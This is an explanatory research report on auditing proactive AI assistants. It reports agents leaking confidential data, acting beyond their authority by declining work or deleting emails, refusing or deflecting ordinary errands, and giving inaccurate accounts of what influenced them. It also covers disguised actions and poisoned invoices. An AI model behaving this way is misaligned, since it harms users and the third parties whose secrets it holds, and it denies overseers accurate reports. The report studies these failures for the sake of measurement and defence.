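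| Legal question | If it only suggests | If it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a legal ground for reading and inferring? | Needed | Still needed, on the same terms |
| Does special-category data need an exception? | Yes | Yes, and passing it on needs one too |
| Is the purpose compatible? | The company must check the inference and the suggestion | It must also check the action |
| Who receives the data? | Only the user, unless others see her screen | Possibly a manager, a shop or a friend |
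| Is it an automated decision? | Rarely, unless another organisation relies heavily on it | Possibly, if the effects are significant |
| Is the user exempt as a private person? | Usually, at home | Less surely, if it publishes something or serves her work |
| Is the user bound by the result? | No | Agency and contract law decide |

A company that limits its assistant to suggestions therefore avoids questions about disclosure and most questions about automated decisions, but it still has to justify what the assistant reads and infers. If it can't, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, even if the assistant never sent a message.

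## How well do current assistants respect these norms when tested?

Most tests of these norms give an assistant an ordinary errand and access to private material, then check what it passes on. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) built simulated workspaces with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. For each of 117 errands, they listed which information available to the assistant had to appear in its output and which had to be left out, given who would receive it.

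Across 15 AI models, an average of 67.9% of outputs contained something from the forbidden list, and 68.8% included everything the errand required. Twelve of the models leaked forbidden information on more than half of the errands.

Being good at the errands did little to prevent leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required items 96.6% of the time but leaked 98.3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 included them 81.2% of the time and leaked 13.7% of the time. GPT-5.4's leak rate was almost as low, at 18.8%, but it refused or deflected 41.9% of the errands. Among those it attempted, its leak rate was 32.4% (18.8/58.1), compared with 14.0% for Claude.

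These models read the contents of the apps as text and wrote one reply. Goel and Gurevych also had two of the models operate the apps on screen. Many of those runs hit the step limit before the model had sent or saved anything. In the runs where the model did send or save something, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 out of 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 out of 10.

In one of these runs, the user said that Nora wanted a status update and asked the assistant to message her what was left on the to-do list. Opus sent all 12 items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. This is partly defensible, because the user had asked for what was left and all 12 items were still to be done, but a human secretary would probably have guessed that Nora meant work. The scores depend on many such judgements, and people often disagree about them. Other leaks are harder to excuse, such as when Sonnet put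 confidential personnel information about three people who report to the user into an update for a colleague.

The researchers generated the errands with a search that favoured those on which other AI models had leaked. The errands are therefore harder than those in a normal week, and the 67.9% doesn't estimate how often assistants leak in daily use. The differences between models are more informative, since all of them were tested on the same errands.

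### Six tasks in a row

An assistant that works all week needs a much lower failure rate than one that does a single task. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new mail and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact had a hidden list of the people allowed to know it. Nothing in the mail was labelled confidential, so the models had to infer what was.

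Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, leaking nothing in 89.5% of tasks. But it completed only 52.9% of the six-task sequences without a leak, which is about what we would expect if leaks were independent across tasks (0.895⁶ is 51%). Kimi K2 avoided leaks in 68.1% of tasks and 13.0% of sequences.

Users would have trouble noticing the leaks, because 86% to 92% of them, depending on the model, occurred in tasks that the assistant completed successfully. In a pilot study, an agent scheduling a meeting to dismiss an employee added the meeting to the calendar as requested, but also revealed to the employee that there had been a covert investigation.

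Staab and colleagues then tried a defence, also called PrivacyFlow, that makes the model check what recipients could learn before it acts. The model drafts a plan, notes where each piece of information came from and why somebody shared it, and estimates what each recipient already knows and could work out from the new message. In the pilot, a meeting agenda mentioned "remediation actions" and deviations from procedure, which was enough for a manager to work out that he was under audit. After the check, the model carries out a trimmed plan, drops it, or consults the user. An assistant would need a similar check in the job case, where politely refusing a long project can reveal a job search.

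With PrivacyFlow, the share of sequences without a leak rose by 22 to 55 percentage points, reaching 75.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's average usefulness score fell only slightly, from 0.970 to 0.942, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.902 to 0.716. Gemini also took almost four times as long with PrivacyFlow.

Consulting the user seems to help even more. GPT-5.4 completed 69.9% of sequences with no leak and at least half marks for usefulness, or 98.2% if everything the user approved counts as acceptable. It consulted the user in 89.4% of tasks to get these results. The "user" was an AI model that accepted most plans with little objection, much as tired people do. The user's approval also wouldn't be enough for a secret that belongs to her sister, but it counts as enough in the higher figure. Models from one family, Google's Gemini, wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the results,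 so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

### Does it help to tell a model to be discreet?

The simplest defence is to tell the assistant to respect privacy, but results conflict on how well this works. Goel and Gurevych tried three such prompts on three models. Leakage on attempted errands fell from an average of 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the models also included more of what the errand required. In the PrivacyFlow study, a privacy instruction changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with it.

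The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the difference. Goel and Gurevych's prompts gave the model something specific to do. One had it name the recipient, and what such a recipient should normally see, before it wrote anything. The PrivacyFlow prompt was a general instruction to preserve the user's privacy. However, the comparison is rough, because the two teams tested different models and the PrivacyFlow tasks involved much more searching.

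Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* supports the same explanation. It describes PrivacyChecker, which has a model fill in the five parameters of contextual integrity for each piece of information and mark it "allow" or "withhold". On PrivacyLens, an existing set of test cases, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33% to 8%. Microsoft also tested OpenAI's o3 with working tools such as Gmail, comparing PrivacyChecker with a prompt that asked for "the highest level of discretion and security". With two tools, o3 leaked in 24.3% of cases under the general prompt and 6.7% with PrivacyChecker. With three tools, the rates were 28.6% and 16.7%, so PrivacyChecker helped less as the work became more complicated.

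The approach began with form-filling. *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on common web forms that people had annotated, and found that prompting models to reason in terms of contextual integrity worked well. Forms are an easy case, though, because each one has a known recipient and requests each item separately. Nora's status update had no known recipient and no separate requests, and the same is true of most of what a proactive assistant would write.

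A developer can also train the reasoning into the model. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues used about 700 artificial examples, rewarding models for completing a task with appropriate information and penalising them for disclosing anything else. In Microsoft's figures, making a small Mistral model reason about each item first, without training, cut its leak rate on PrivacyLens from 47.9% to 28.8%. But its helpfulness also fell, from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3, because it withheld information the task needed. After training, it leaked in 31.1% of cases and scored 1.84 for helpfulness. Two Qwen models also improved, but Llama-3.1-8B, which had leaked least to begin with, did not (18.2% before and 18.5% after). These are small, old models, and those that improved still leaked in about a third of cases.

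Fixed rules may work better than relying on a model where someone can write the rules down. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models acting for users on platforms that want the users' data. A simple rule-following program did better than the models, and neither a checklist nor a firewall closed more than a small part of the gap.

### What clicks give away

All these tests examine the text an assistant sends or saves. An assistant on the web also clicks and scrolls, which the website can record. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study for the browser company Brave, examined this on Amazon and eBay. The researchers gave shopping agents background about invented customers, some of it irrelevant to the purchase. One customer has diabetes, is recently divorced, and wants cheap glucose test strips. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search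 box or by clicking on a filter or product category meant for divorced people.

The researchers ran 180 shopping tasks with three OpenAI models and two agent programs, 1,080 runs in all, and found oversharing in every combination. Their headline result is that agents overshare five times as much through behaviour as through text. That figure comes from GPT-4o using Browser-Use on Amazon, where 905 clicks and similar actions directly referred to an irrelevant detail, compared with 182 pieces of text. On eBay, the same combination produced 28 such actions and 58 such pieces of text. Including disclosures that an observer would have to infer, the Amazon totals become 950 and 507, a ratio of less than two to one. A filter on outgoing text would still miss the many disclosures made through behaviour.

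All irrelevant details also count equally. A click that reveals a preference for Bluetooth adds as much to the total as one that reveals a divorce, although most people would mind only the second.

In a small trial with 13 customers, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised its oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Roh and colleagues suspect that the instruction drew the model's attention to the details it was meant to ignore. Removing those details before the agent started worked better and raised task completion by up to 17.9 points. A proactive assistant can't do this at first, because it has to read widely to find out what might need doing. But once it has chosen a task, it could hand the work to a second program that sees only what the task requires.

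Commercial products have similar faults. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* reports that in September 2025 Perplexity's Comet browser copied a user's conversation history into the search box of another company's website. Brave makes a competing browser, and this was a single observation.

Even the list of websites an agent visits is revealing. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies research agents that run on the user's own machine and visit 70 to 140 sites to answer one question. An internet provider or an employer's IT department, for example, can see which sites the agent visits and when, but can't read the pages. By the researchers' own measure, such an observer could recover over 73% of the substance of the user's request. Over several sessions, it could also work out up to 19 of 32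 personal traits of invented users. Countermeasures, such as visiting fewer distinctive sites, reduced the observer's success by an average of 29% and hardly affected the agent's answers.

This complicates the advice to keep an assistant on the user's own computer. A local model keeps her messages away from a technology company, but its browsing passes through whatever network she is on. In the job case, an assistant that researched other employers from her desk could alert her employer even if it sent no messages and changed nothing. A cloud assistant would do that browsing from the provider's computers, so it wouldn't pass through her employer's network.

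### A filter on what the assistant remembers

An assistant can also check information before storing it. GUM's privacy filter does this using the theory's questions. For each new observation, it retrieves what GUM has recorded about the user's sharing habits. It then uses a language model to determine whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of information it is, whom it concerns, who the recipient is, and whether it should pass the filter. In one example from the paper, a professor types a banking password. GUM has only recorded him discussing money with his wife, so the filter blocks the observation. The filter identifies GUM itself as the recipient, which fits the view that an assistant with a memory is more than a tool.

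In the email study, participants judged 180 propositions and flagged 7 of them, about 4%, as breaches of their privacy. Shaikh and colleagues call that "a non-negligible number". At that rate, an assistant that stored 50 propositions a day would store about two that its user objected to. Five of the seven came from two people. One was surprised that GUM had named some of their friends, and the other had received the phishing email. The researchers didn't ask the friends for their views. They also didn't test GUM without the filter, so we can't tell from the 4% how many breaches the filter prevented.

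A participant in the separate five-person study had looked at some sensitive topics and discussed them with other people, and the filter inferred from this that it could store them too. The participant objected to this reasoning, saying that GUM's standards should be stricter than its user's habits imply, and wanted to be able to audit the filter. The filter was right to consider the recipient, as contextual integrity requires, but it judged whether GUM was an appropriate recipient by what the participant had told other people.

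Users can't be relied on to catch such mistakes as they happen. Two of the five participants sometimes forgot that the program was watching.

### Was the assistant entitled to act?

Suppose an assistant declines the year-long project in the user's name, with a polite message that doesn't mention job adverts. It could get full marks on a test like Goel and Gurevych's, which looks for forbidden items in the output, even though the user never decided to decline.

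A few recent tests come closer to this problem. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company and had 17 models search an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files for work that nobody had asked the assistant to do, and then do it. Scores on the 120 tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. The weakest models mostly overlooked tasks, while the strongest found them but made mistakes doing them. To find a task, a model had to recognise, for instance, that the employee owed somebody a report, and it was penalised for taking on a colleague's work. But the researchers authorised every change in advance, so a model couldn't lose marks for failing to ask first.

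In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), the assistant watches with read-only tools and can only propose help. It gets the tools that change things only after the simulated user accepts. This design is sensible for a product, but as a test it can't show whether a model would wait for acceptance if it had those tools from the start.

Two other tests measure permission directly. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, such as by deleting emails when the user had only asked which ones could go. They ran the tasks 6,864 times in total, using four models. In 19.2% of runs, the agent did something its user hadn't authorised. The rate was similar whether or not the act caused direct harm (17.9% and 20.8%), so a test for harm alone would have missed many of these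 cases. Giving the models more computation for reasoning made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though this may be because more cautious agents both consult more and overstep less.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) used pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect. In one pair, an agent considers moving a meeting after the user has either told it to or only asked it to look for conflicts. When the user hadn't requested the action, all ten models' willingness to take it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among the three students who supplied the human judgements, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and a majority still favoured acting without a request in 8 of the 12 pairs. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to the models, which is worrying for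 any action that reaches a manager or a friend.

Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to do the task itself than when it judged an action described to it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, and models doing the task chose their own actions, some of which may have been milder. Still, a company that tests its assistant by asking what it would do could greatly overestimate how often it will stop to ask. The three models that Pochampally tested decided correctly at least 97% of the time when given explicit written rules, so they seem to have trouble with vague permission rather than with following rules.

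Both of these tests begin with an instruction, and the agent has to judge how far it extends. AutoBuddy begins with observation but assumes permission. In the job case, the assistant has no instruction or request from anyone, only a week of browsing. None of these tests varies how strongly such browsing indicates a goal and then checks whether the assistant makes a suggestion or acts.

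## How can an auditor tell whether an assistant acted where it should only have suggested?

An auditor needs a standard for what the assistant should have done. No accepted one exists, so the table below is this report's own proposal. The auditor finds the row for the assistant's response and checks the response against the conditions in all five columns. It is acceptable only if it meets every condition, so high confidence can't make up for missing authority.

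| Response | Appropriate flow | Confidence | Reversibility | Authority | Effect on third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Nothing passes to anyone | None needed | Nothing to undo | None needed | None, unless somebody is in danger |
| Remember | Only people she would tell can read the note | High, unless the note records only what the assistant observed | She can see and delete the note | She knows the assistant keeps such notes | No conclusions about others that they never stated |
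| Suggest | Suitable for anyone who may see the screen | Enough to be worth interrupting her | She can dismiss it | She has turned on unprompted help | Fits the other person's reason for writing |
| Prepare a draft | Holds only what its recipient should learn, and only she can open it | Enough to save her work | It stays put until she sends it | She lets the assistant write this kind of thing | Repeats nothing told in confidence |
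| Ask and then act | Suits the recipient, including what the act implies | Enough to be worth asking | The request shows what she can't undo | She has read and approved this act | Other people agree to the use of their own secrets |
| Act and report | Suits the recipient, including what the act implies | Very high that her instruction covers the case | Easy to undo, or she accepted beforehand that it isn't | An earlier instruction, or an emergency while she can't be reached | Nobody is misled about who decided |

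The auditor has to check each row separately, because a lower response isn't always safer. For example, in a workspace that the user's employer manages, the assistant fails the "remember" row if it keeps a note about her job search, even though it passes the "suggest" row if it shows her the manager's offer.

The next table applies the standard to the three cases, with two possible acts for the illness.

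| Proposed act | Flow | Confidence | Reversibility | Authority | Third parties | Most the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept Ana's lunch | Ana learns only that she is coming | About 80% | She can cancel, awkwardly | None, unless she has told it to accept Ana's lunches | Ana keeps the hour free | Ask and then act, or act and report if she gave that instruction |
| Decline the long project | Hints to her manager that she is leaving | Low | The hint is permanent | None | Her manager plans around a decision she hasn't made | Suggest, by showing her the offer and its deadline |
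| Book the train | The railway learns her name and dates | High, though she may mean to phone | She can cancel a refundable ticket | None, unless she gave a standing instruction | Her sister may want no visitors | Ask and then act |
| Tell her manager the diagnosis | Breaks her sister's confidence | High that she will miss work | Permanent | Only her sister could give it | Her sister is exposed | Draft a request that says "family reasons" |

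Reasonable people will dispute some of these entries. An auditor can change them, but should do so before looking at what the assistant did.

### A record for each action

The auditor starts by collecting a provenance record for every action, a log of the instructions, observations and inferences that led to it. Suppose an assistant has declined the project on its user's behalf. The record should contain the manager's message, the job adverts the user viewed, any note such as "may want to leave", and the reply the assistant sent. It should also name the instruction that permitted the refusal. In this case there would be none, which is the auditor's most important finding.

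Ordinary logs don't record which permission an agent was acting under, and nobody can reliably work it out afterwards. Mishra and Sharad prove this with a small example in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026). A user gives one agent two separate permissions, and the agent then reads and writes in three apps during the same period. The log correctly lists six events, but at least two ways of dividing them between the permissions fit it equally well. Mishra and Sharad therefore put a gateway between the agent and its tools, which attaches an identifier for the permission to each event as it happens. An auditor can then see which permission the agent was working under, but not whether the user meant that permission to cover the action.

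*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement that turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate limiting what the agent may do. Actions that nobody requested would have no certificate, so an auditor could find them by checking whether each action has one.

The record also has to distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it. In their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the job case, the adverts may explain why the assistant declined, but only an instruction could justify declining.

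To run the case again, an auditor needs a more detailed record. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists twelve requirements, which no company has yet tried to meet. They include the exact model version, the source of the randomness in its choices, what the tools read from the outside world at the time, and whether each tool is safe to run twice. Mahale thinks an investigator can use most existing logs to put the steps in order, but not to repeat a step under changed conditions.

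### Labels that travel with data

A record is easier to check if each piece of information carries its own restrictions. Computer scientists call this method information-flow control. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes an extension called "sticky policies", usage limits that stay attached to data when it moves between organisations.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that gives each item an AI agent handles two labels. The confidentiality label can list who may read the item, and the integrity label records how far to trust it. When the agent combines items, the result may go only to people on every list. If only the user and her sister may read the sister's message, and only the user and her manager may read the manager's email, then only the user may read a text based on both. Fides would show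 her the text but refuse to send it to the manager. The integrity label prevents text from an unknown sender from leading to a consequential action.

A language model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can yet work out which document contributed to which sentence. The output therefore has to carry the restrictions of every input, so an assistant that has spent a morning reading the user's email might be unable to send anything to anyone. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this buildup of restrictions "label explosion".

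Fides reduces the problem by keeping some text from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether the user is free on Thursday. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) instead suggests graded labels, which would estimate how much of each source remains in the output.

For an assistant with a memory, the labels must also outlast the task. Girrens and Wang (2026) describe in *SPA* an invoice that an agent stores on Monday and pays on Tuesday. If a fraudster put the account number in the invoice, the stored copy must stay labeled as untrusted. Their system, SPA, keeps these labels, and it cut the success rate of one type of attack to between 0% and 0.2%. But enforcing the labels reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the checks stopped outside information from determining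 actions. Proactive assistants get most of their ideas from outside information, so their completion rate could fall even further.

An auditor can avoid that problem by using the labels to find cases to review. The system allows the action but marks it if the recipient wasn't on the list, and the auditor reads the marked cases first.

Somebody still has to write the labels, and models do it badly. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) had six models label 105 invented documents, mostly from a clinic, using fields based on contextual integrity. The models correctly judged how sensitive a document was 78% to 86% of the time, but the worst model got the list of permitted readers right for only 23% of documents. Labelling the same documents five times with an identical request changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions about who could see what. Thornton and colleagues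 conclude that an accountable person should write the policy. A family can't appoint one as a clinic can, so a user's assistant would need simple defaults, such as keeping what relatives write away from the user's employer.

Labels can also miss a source's influence when none of its wording appears in the action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) distinguishes three routes from a source to an action. The agent may copy or paraphrase the source, let it affect a decision, or store it and use it days later. A polite refusal to the manager takes the second route if the job adverts influenced it but it contains nothing from them. Cai and colleagues' auditing tool scored an F1 of 0.93 at detecting the three routes on 400 scenarios they built, compared with 0.52 for Fides. For the second route, the tool checks whether the action would still have happened with neutral text in place of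 the source.

### Running the case again

An auditor can test this with counterfactual replay, which means restoring the situation just before the action, changing or removing one observation, and letting the assistant continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a simple version for search agents, which deletes one document from the search results and reruns everything after that point.

One rerun is weak evidence, because assistants behave differently each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes part of this variation to how providers' computers process many requests together. The auditor therefore needs unchanged reruns as a baseline. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and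 Soulis (2026) use such a baseline to test whether a model can repair another agent's failed task. They run the task five times with the repair and five times with the agent's original action, then subtract the second success rate from the first so that they don't credit the repair with successes that would have happened anyway.

Suppose an auditor replays the invented refusal 100 times with nothing changed. The assistant declines the project 58 times and shows the user the offer 42 times. The auditor then replaces the job adverts with the same number of pages about holidays, and the assistant declines only 14 times in 100. Next, the auditor leaves the adverts alone and replaces some recipes the user had read. The assistant declines 56 times in 100, so editing the user's history doesn't seem to matter in itself.

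The adverts raised the refusal rate from 14% to 58%, a difference of 44 percentage points (95% interval about 31 to 55). The auditor can report that the assistant used the user's private browsing to answer her manager, and that the record contains no instruction permitting this. A single rerun without the adverts could easily have misled the auditor, because 42 of the 100 reruns with the adverts also ended without a refusal.

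The 14 remaining refusals had some other cause, perhaps a full calendar. The assistant had no authority to make these either, so an auditor can tell that it overstepped without using replay. Replay shows what the assistant relied on, so the company can work out what to fix and the user can work out what her manager may have learned.

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, for a test of 500 programming tasks, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of the test and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36.

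Replaying a decision with one observation removed can wrongly clear an assistant. If the user's history includes both job adverts and a recruiter's email, either might be enough to make the assistant decline, so removing only one would change nothing. The auditor should therefore also remove related observations together. Mahale gives a less obvious example, a chain of four steps in which the most important step has a measured effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten. That step affects the outcome both directly and through a later step, and in those runs the two effects cancel. Similarly, the adverts could make an assistant more likely to decline but also more likely to ask first, so removing them might not change what it does.

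The auditor can test in the same way whether the assistant was acting on the user's authority. If the user once told the assistant to turn down new work until June, the auditor can delete that instruction and see whether the assistant still turns down work just as often. If it does, it wasn't relying on the instruction.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its example is an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. The agent sees her address in a trusted directory, but also sees an old note and an untrusted message that name other people. It may choose the right address even if the wrong sources influenced it, and that influence would be visible only if the directory entry were missing. Across 450 tasks, the researchers changed only whether a statement's source was marked as trusted. The models'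 actions differed in 5.4% of cases where the statement conflicted with the right answer, and in 1.7% where it agreed. Untrusted statements still pulled the models away from the right answer, though less than trusted ones did. These rates come from a deliberately difficult test, mostly of small models, so they don't measure how often such differences occur in daily use.

The auditor should run all replays on a copy of the user's accounts in which sending does nothing, because the first batch would otherwise send 58 refusals to the user's manager.

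### Changing one parameter of the flow

Replay explains what the assistant has already done. To test how it would treat new cases, the auditor builds variations that each change one parameter of contextual integrity. In the table, the sister's message about her diagnosis means the user will miss two days of work, and the assistant can write a request for leave.

| Parameter | What the auditor changes | What should change in the response |
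|---|---|---|
| Subject | The diagnosis is the user's own | The assistant may ask her whether to mention it |
| Sender | A cousin passes on the sister's news | Nothing, because it is still the sister's secret |
| Recipient | The message is for the user's husband | A draft may mention the illness |
| Information type | The sister is moving house | A draft may give the reason |
| Transmission principle | The sister adds, "Tell your boss why if it helps" | A draft may mention the illness |

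The row for the cousin is included because an assistant's behavior should also stay the same when the norm does. An assistant that never shared anyone's news would pass most privacy tests but be useless to the husband.

Two of the tests in the last section contain parts of this method. Goel and Gurevych sorted their errands by whether the trap was private material next to the relevant items, a vague request, or an unsuitable recipient. These traps roughly match information type, transmission principle and recipient. Their automatic scoring agreed closely with two human judges, so an auditor wouldn't have to read every output. The test by Staab and colleagues includes lists of permitted recipients, so an auditor could easily swap one recipient for another.

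The expected answers are harder to establish. Three outside experts labelled which evidence was allowed to settle each choice in part of Liao's material, and they agreed exactly on only 67% of labels. An auditor should ask several people beforehand what the right response is and exclude the variations on which they disagree.

The auditor should also vary how strongly the observations point to a goal, which none of the tests in the last section did. In the first version, the user has read one job advert. In the second she has read adverts for a week, in the third she has also updated her CV, and in the fourth she has also told a friend that she will resign in June. The assistant's suggestions can reasonably become more specific as the evidence gets stronger. But it should never decline the project, because even the message to her friend doesn't tell the assistant to do anything. If it declines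 the project in 1% of runs of the first version and 60% of runs of the last, it is treating confidence about her goal as permission to act.

### Confidence for each kind of action

The auditor then checks the assistant's calibration separately for each kind of action. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 replies, each with 95% confidence. The user wanted 873 (97%) of the 900 replies to friends about lunch, but only 70 of the 100 to managers. Overall, 94.3% of the replies were right, so the assistant looks almost perfectly calibrated. But 30% of its replies to managers were wrong, six times the rate its confidence implies, and those mistakes do the most damage.

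The auditor needs a reasonable number of cases for each kind of action. If 70 of 100 replies are right, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 78%, which is enough to reject a claimed accuracy of 95%. The auditor could conclude very little from ten replies. The accuracy that matters also differs between kinds of action, because the threshold for acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

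An assistant that acts on standing instructions should have two confidence figures, one for whether the user wants the result and one for whether her instruction covers it. The auditor checks the first against what the user says she wanted, and the second against the instruction's wording and what the user says she meant by it.

### Asking people about actions they didn't request

Only the user can say whether she wanted an action, so the auditor has to ask her. The auditor should choose actions at random from the assistant's log rather than from complaints, because people don't complain about things they never noticed. The sample should include actions she approved, since she may have tapped "yes" without reading.

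It helps to ask the user about the result and the permission separately. The auditor might show her what the assistant did and ask, "Did you want this to happen?", then "Had you told it to do this?" and "Would you have wanted it to ask?" Her answers to the last two may differ, because people sometimes forget instructions they gave. The auditor should hold back the assistant's explanation until she has answered, because a plausible reason could change her mind.

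Suppose users welcomed 80 of 100 sampled actions but had authorised only 50, all of which they welcomed. In the other 30 welcome cases, the assistant guessed well but acted without permission. A satisfaction survey would count those 30 as successes and give the assistant 80%, but the audit should count them as violations.

The auditor could also question the people who received the messages, but asking a user's sister how she felt about an assistant's reply would tell her that software had read her news. The auditor should therefore recruit pairs of people who both agree to take part, although such pairs may be on better terms than most.

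### How many cases are enough?

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the auditor finds one violation among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. When there are no violations, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

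For an assistant that takes 200 actions a day, a violation rate of 1% would mean two violations a day, and 0.1% would mean one every five days. One every five days might be tolerable for provisional calendar entries, but not for letters to a manager. An auditor would need to sample letters separately, because 3,000 calendar entries without a violation are no evidence about letters.

An auditor who finds violations should report a range for the violation rate. The 7 privacy complaints about 180 of GUM's statements give a rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars makes them too small when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. For the GUM complaints, that formula gives about 1% to 7%. For no violations in 300 cases, it gives 0% to 0%, which would mean the audit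 had proved that the assistant never commits violations.

Even 2% to 8% is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and two people made five of the seven complaints. If the study had recruited two more people like them, the rate could have been much higher. An auditor who reviews 3,000 actions learns more if they are spread evenly across 300 users than across ten.

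These calculations apply only to random samples of real use. Staged cases show what an assistant can do wrong, and they are often the only way to study rare situations, but an auditor can't conclude from 3,000 staged cases without an error that the error rate in people's homes is below 0.1%.

### Stated reasons

Asking the assistant why it declined the project would take much less work. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested how far such answers can be trusted. They asked eleven leading models the same questions with and without a user's suggested answer. If a model gave the suggested answer only when it had seen the suggestion, they counted the suggestion as influential. Nine of the models reported the influence in only 1% to 31% of those cases. GPT-5 mini reported it in 71%, but it also reported an influence in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made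 no difference.

Reading a model's reasoning may not solve the problem. The researchers trained one model to acknowledge influences while it reasoned. It became fairly good at this, but the statements about influences in its final answers were no more accurate than chance. Training on the final statements worked better. For one small model, it raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on influential and on uninfluential suggestions) from 0.49 to 0.86.

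These figures come from quiz questions, so they may be different for assistants that send messages. Still, an auditor should treat the assistant's explanation as a lead to check. If the assistant says it declined because the calendar was full, the auditor can empty the calendar and see whether it still declines.

### A log is a diary

A complete record of why an assistant acted would contain the private details it saw, such as job adverts the user read or a sister's diagnosis, and every conclusion it drew from them. If the user's employer manages the workspace, an audit could show the employer what the assistant should have kept private.

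Part of the answer is to keep less in the log. Mishra and Sharad's design records which permission was in force, what kind of action the agent took and which item it used, but not the item's contents. *AOHP* (2026) describes an operating system that gives the agent a reference instead of the private text and keeps evidence for an audit. But such a log can still reveal a lot. If it shows forty visits to a job-search site followed by a reply to a manager, an auditor could easily infer that the user is thinking of leaving, without seeing the contents of the pages or the reply.

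Replay, by contrast, needs the original text. Mahale proposes keeping these records for as long as a system's technical documentation, which is ten years for high-risk systems in the EU. Few people would want their messages kept that long to check on their assistant. It would be better to encrypt the full record under the user's key and delete most of it after a few weeks unless she disputes something. The company would hold a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed reported any such protection.

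### Unusual users and disguised actions

People who agree to an audit tend to trust the researchers and have little to hide, so they aren't typical users. A woman concealing a job search from her employer, or a friendship from a jealous partner, has good reason to refuse, yet she would suffer most from a mistake. Invented users can stand in for some of the people who refuse, but when an AI model plays them, it may approve requests more or less readily than a person would. An auditor can use invented users to look for serious failures and real volunteers to estimate how common ordinary failures are.

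A company can also make its assistant look restrained by classifying actions as something else. The label-based systems described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) always allow tool calls that someone has classified as inconsequential. If "save draft" is one of those calls, the assistant can save a draft that will be sent at noon unless the user objects, and nobody will check it.

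The auditor should classify each response by what happened after it, including how many drafts users sent unchanged within five seconds and whether the default took effect when users did nothing. Planted mistakes can test drafts as well as approvals. If users press "send" on 90 of 100 test drafts addressed to the wrong person, the assistant is in effect choosing who gets the message, and its drafts should meet the conditions for "act and report".

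### Who could do the audit?

The company that makes the assistant can carry out every step, because it has the records, the exact model and enough computing power for thousands of replays. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result. It could at least publish its decision table before the audit and its counts for each kind of action afterwards.

Independent researchers can do part of the audit without the company's help. They can open two accounts with identical invented lives, use one to browse job adverts, and send both the same project offer. With enough pairs, this is a rough counterfactual replay. But they can't tell if the company changes the model between two runs, or see the assistant's notes or confidence. To do the whole audit, they would need a fixed version of the model, a test copy in which tools have no real effects, and a random sample of records from users who have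 agreed. They would also need the right to publish without the company's approval.

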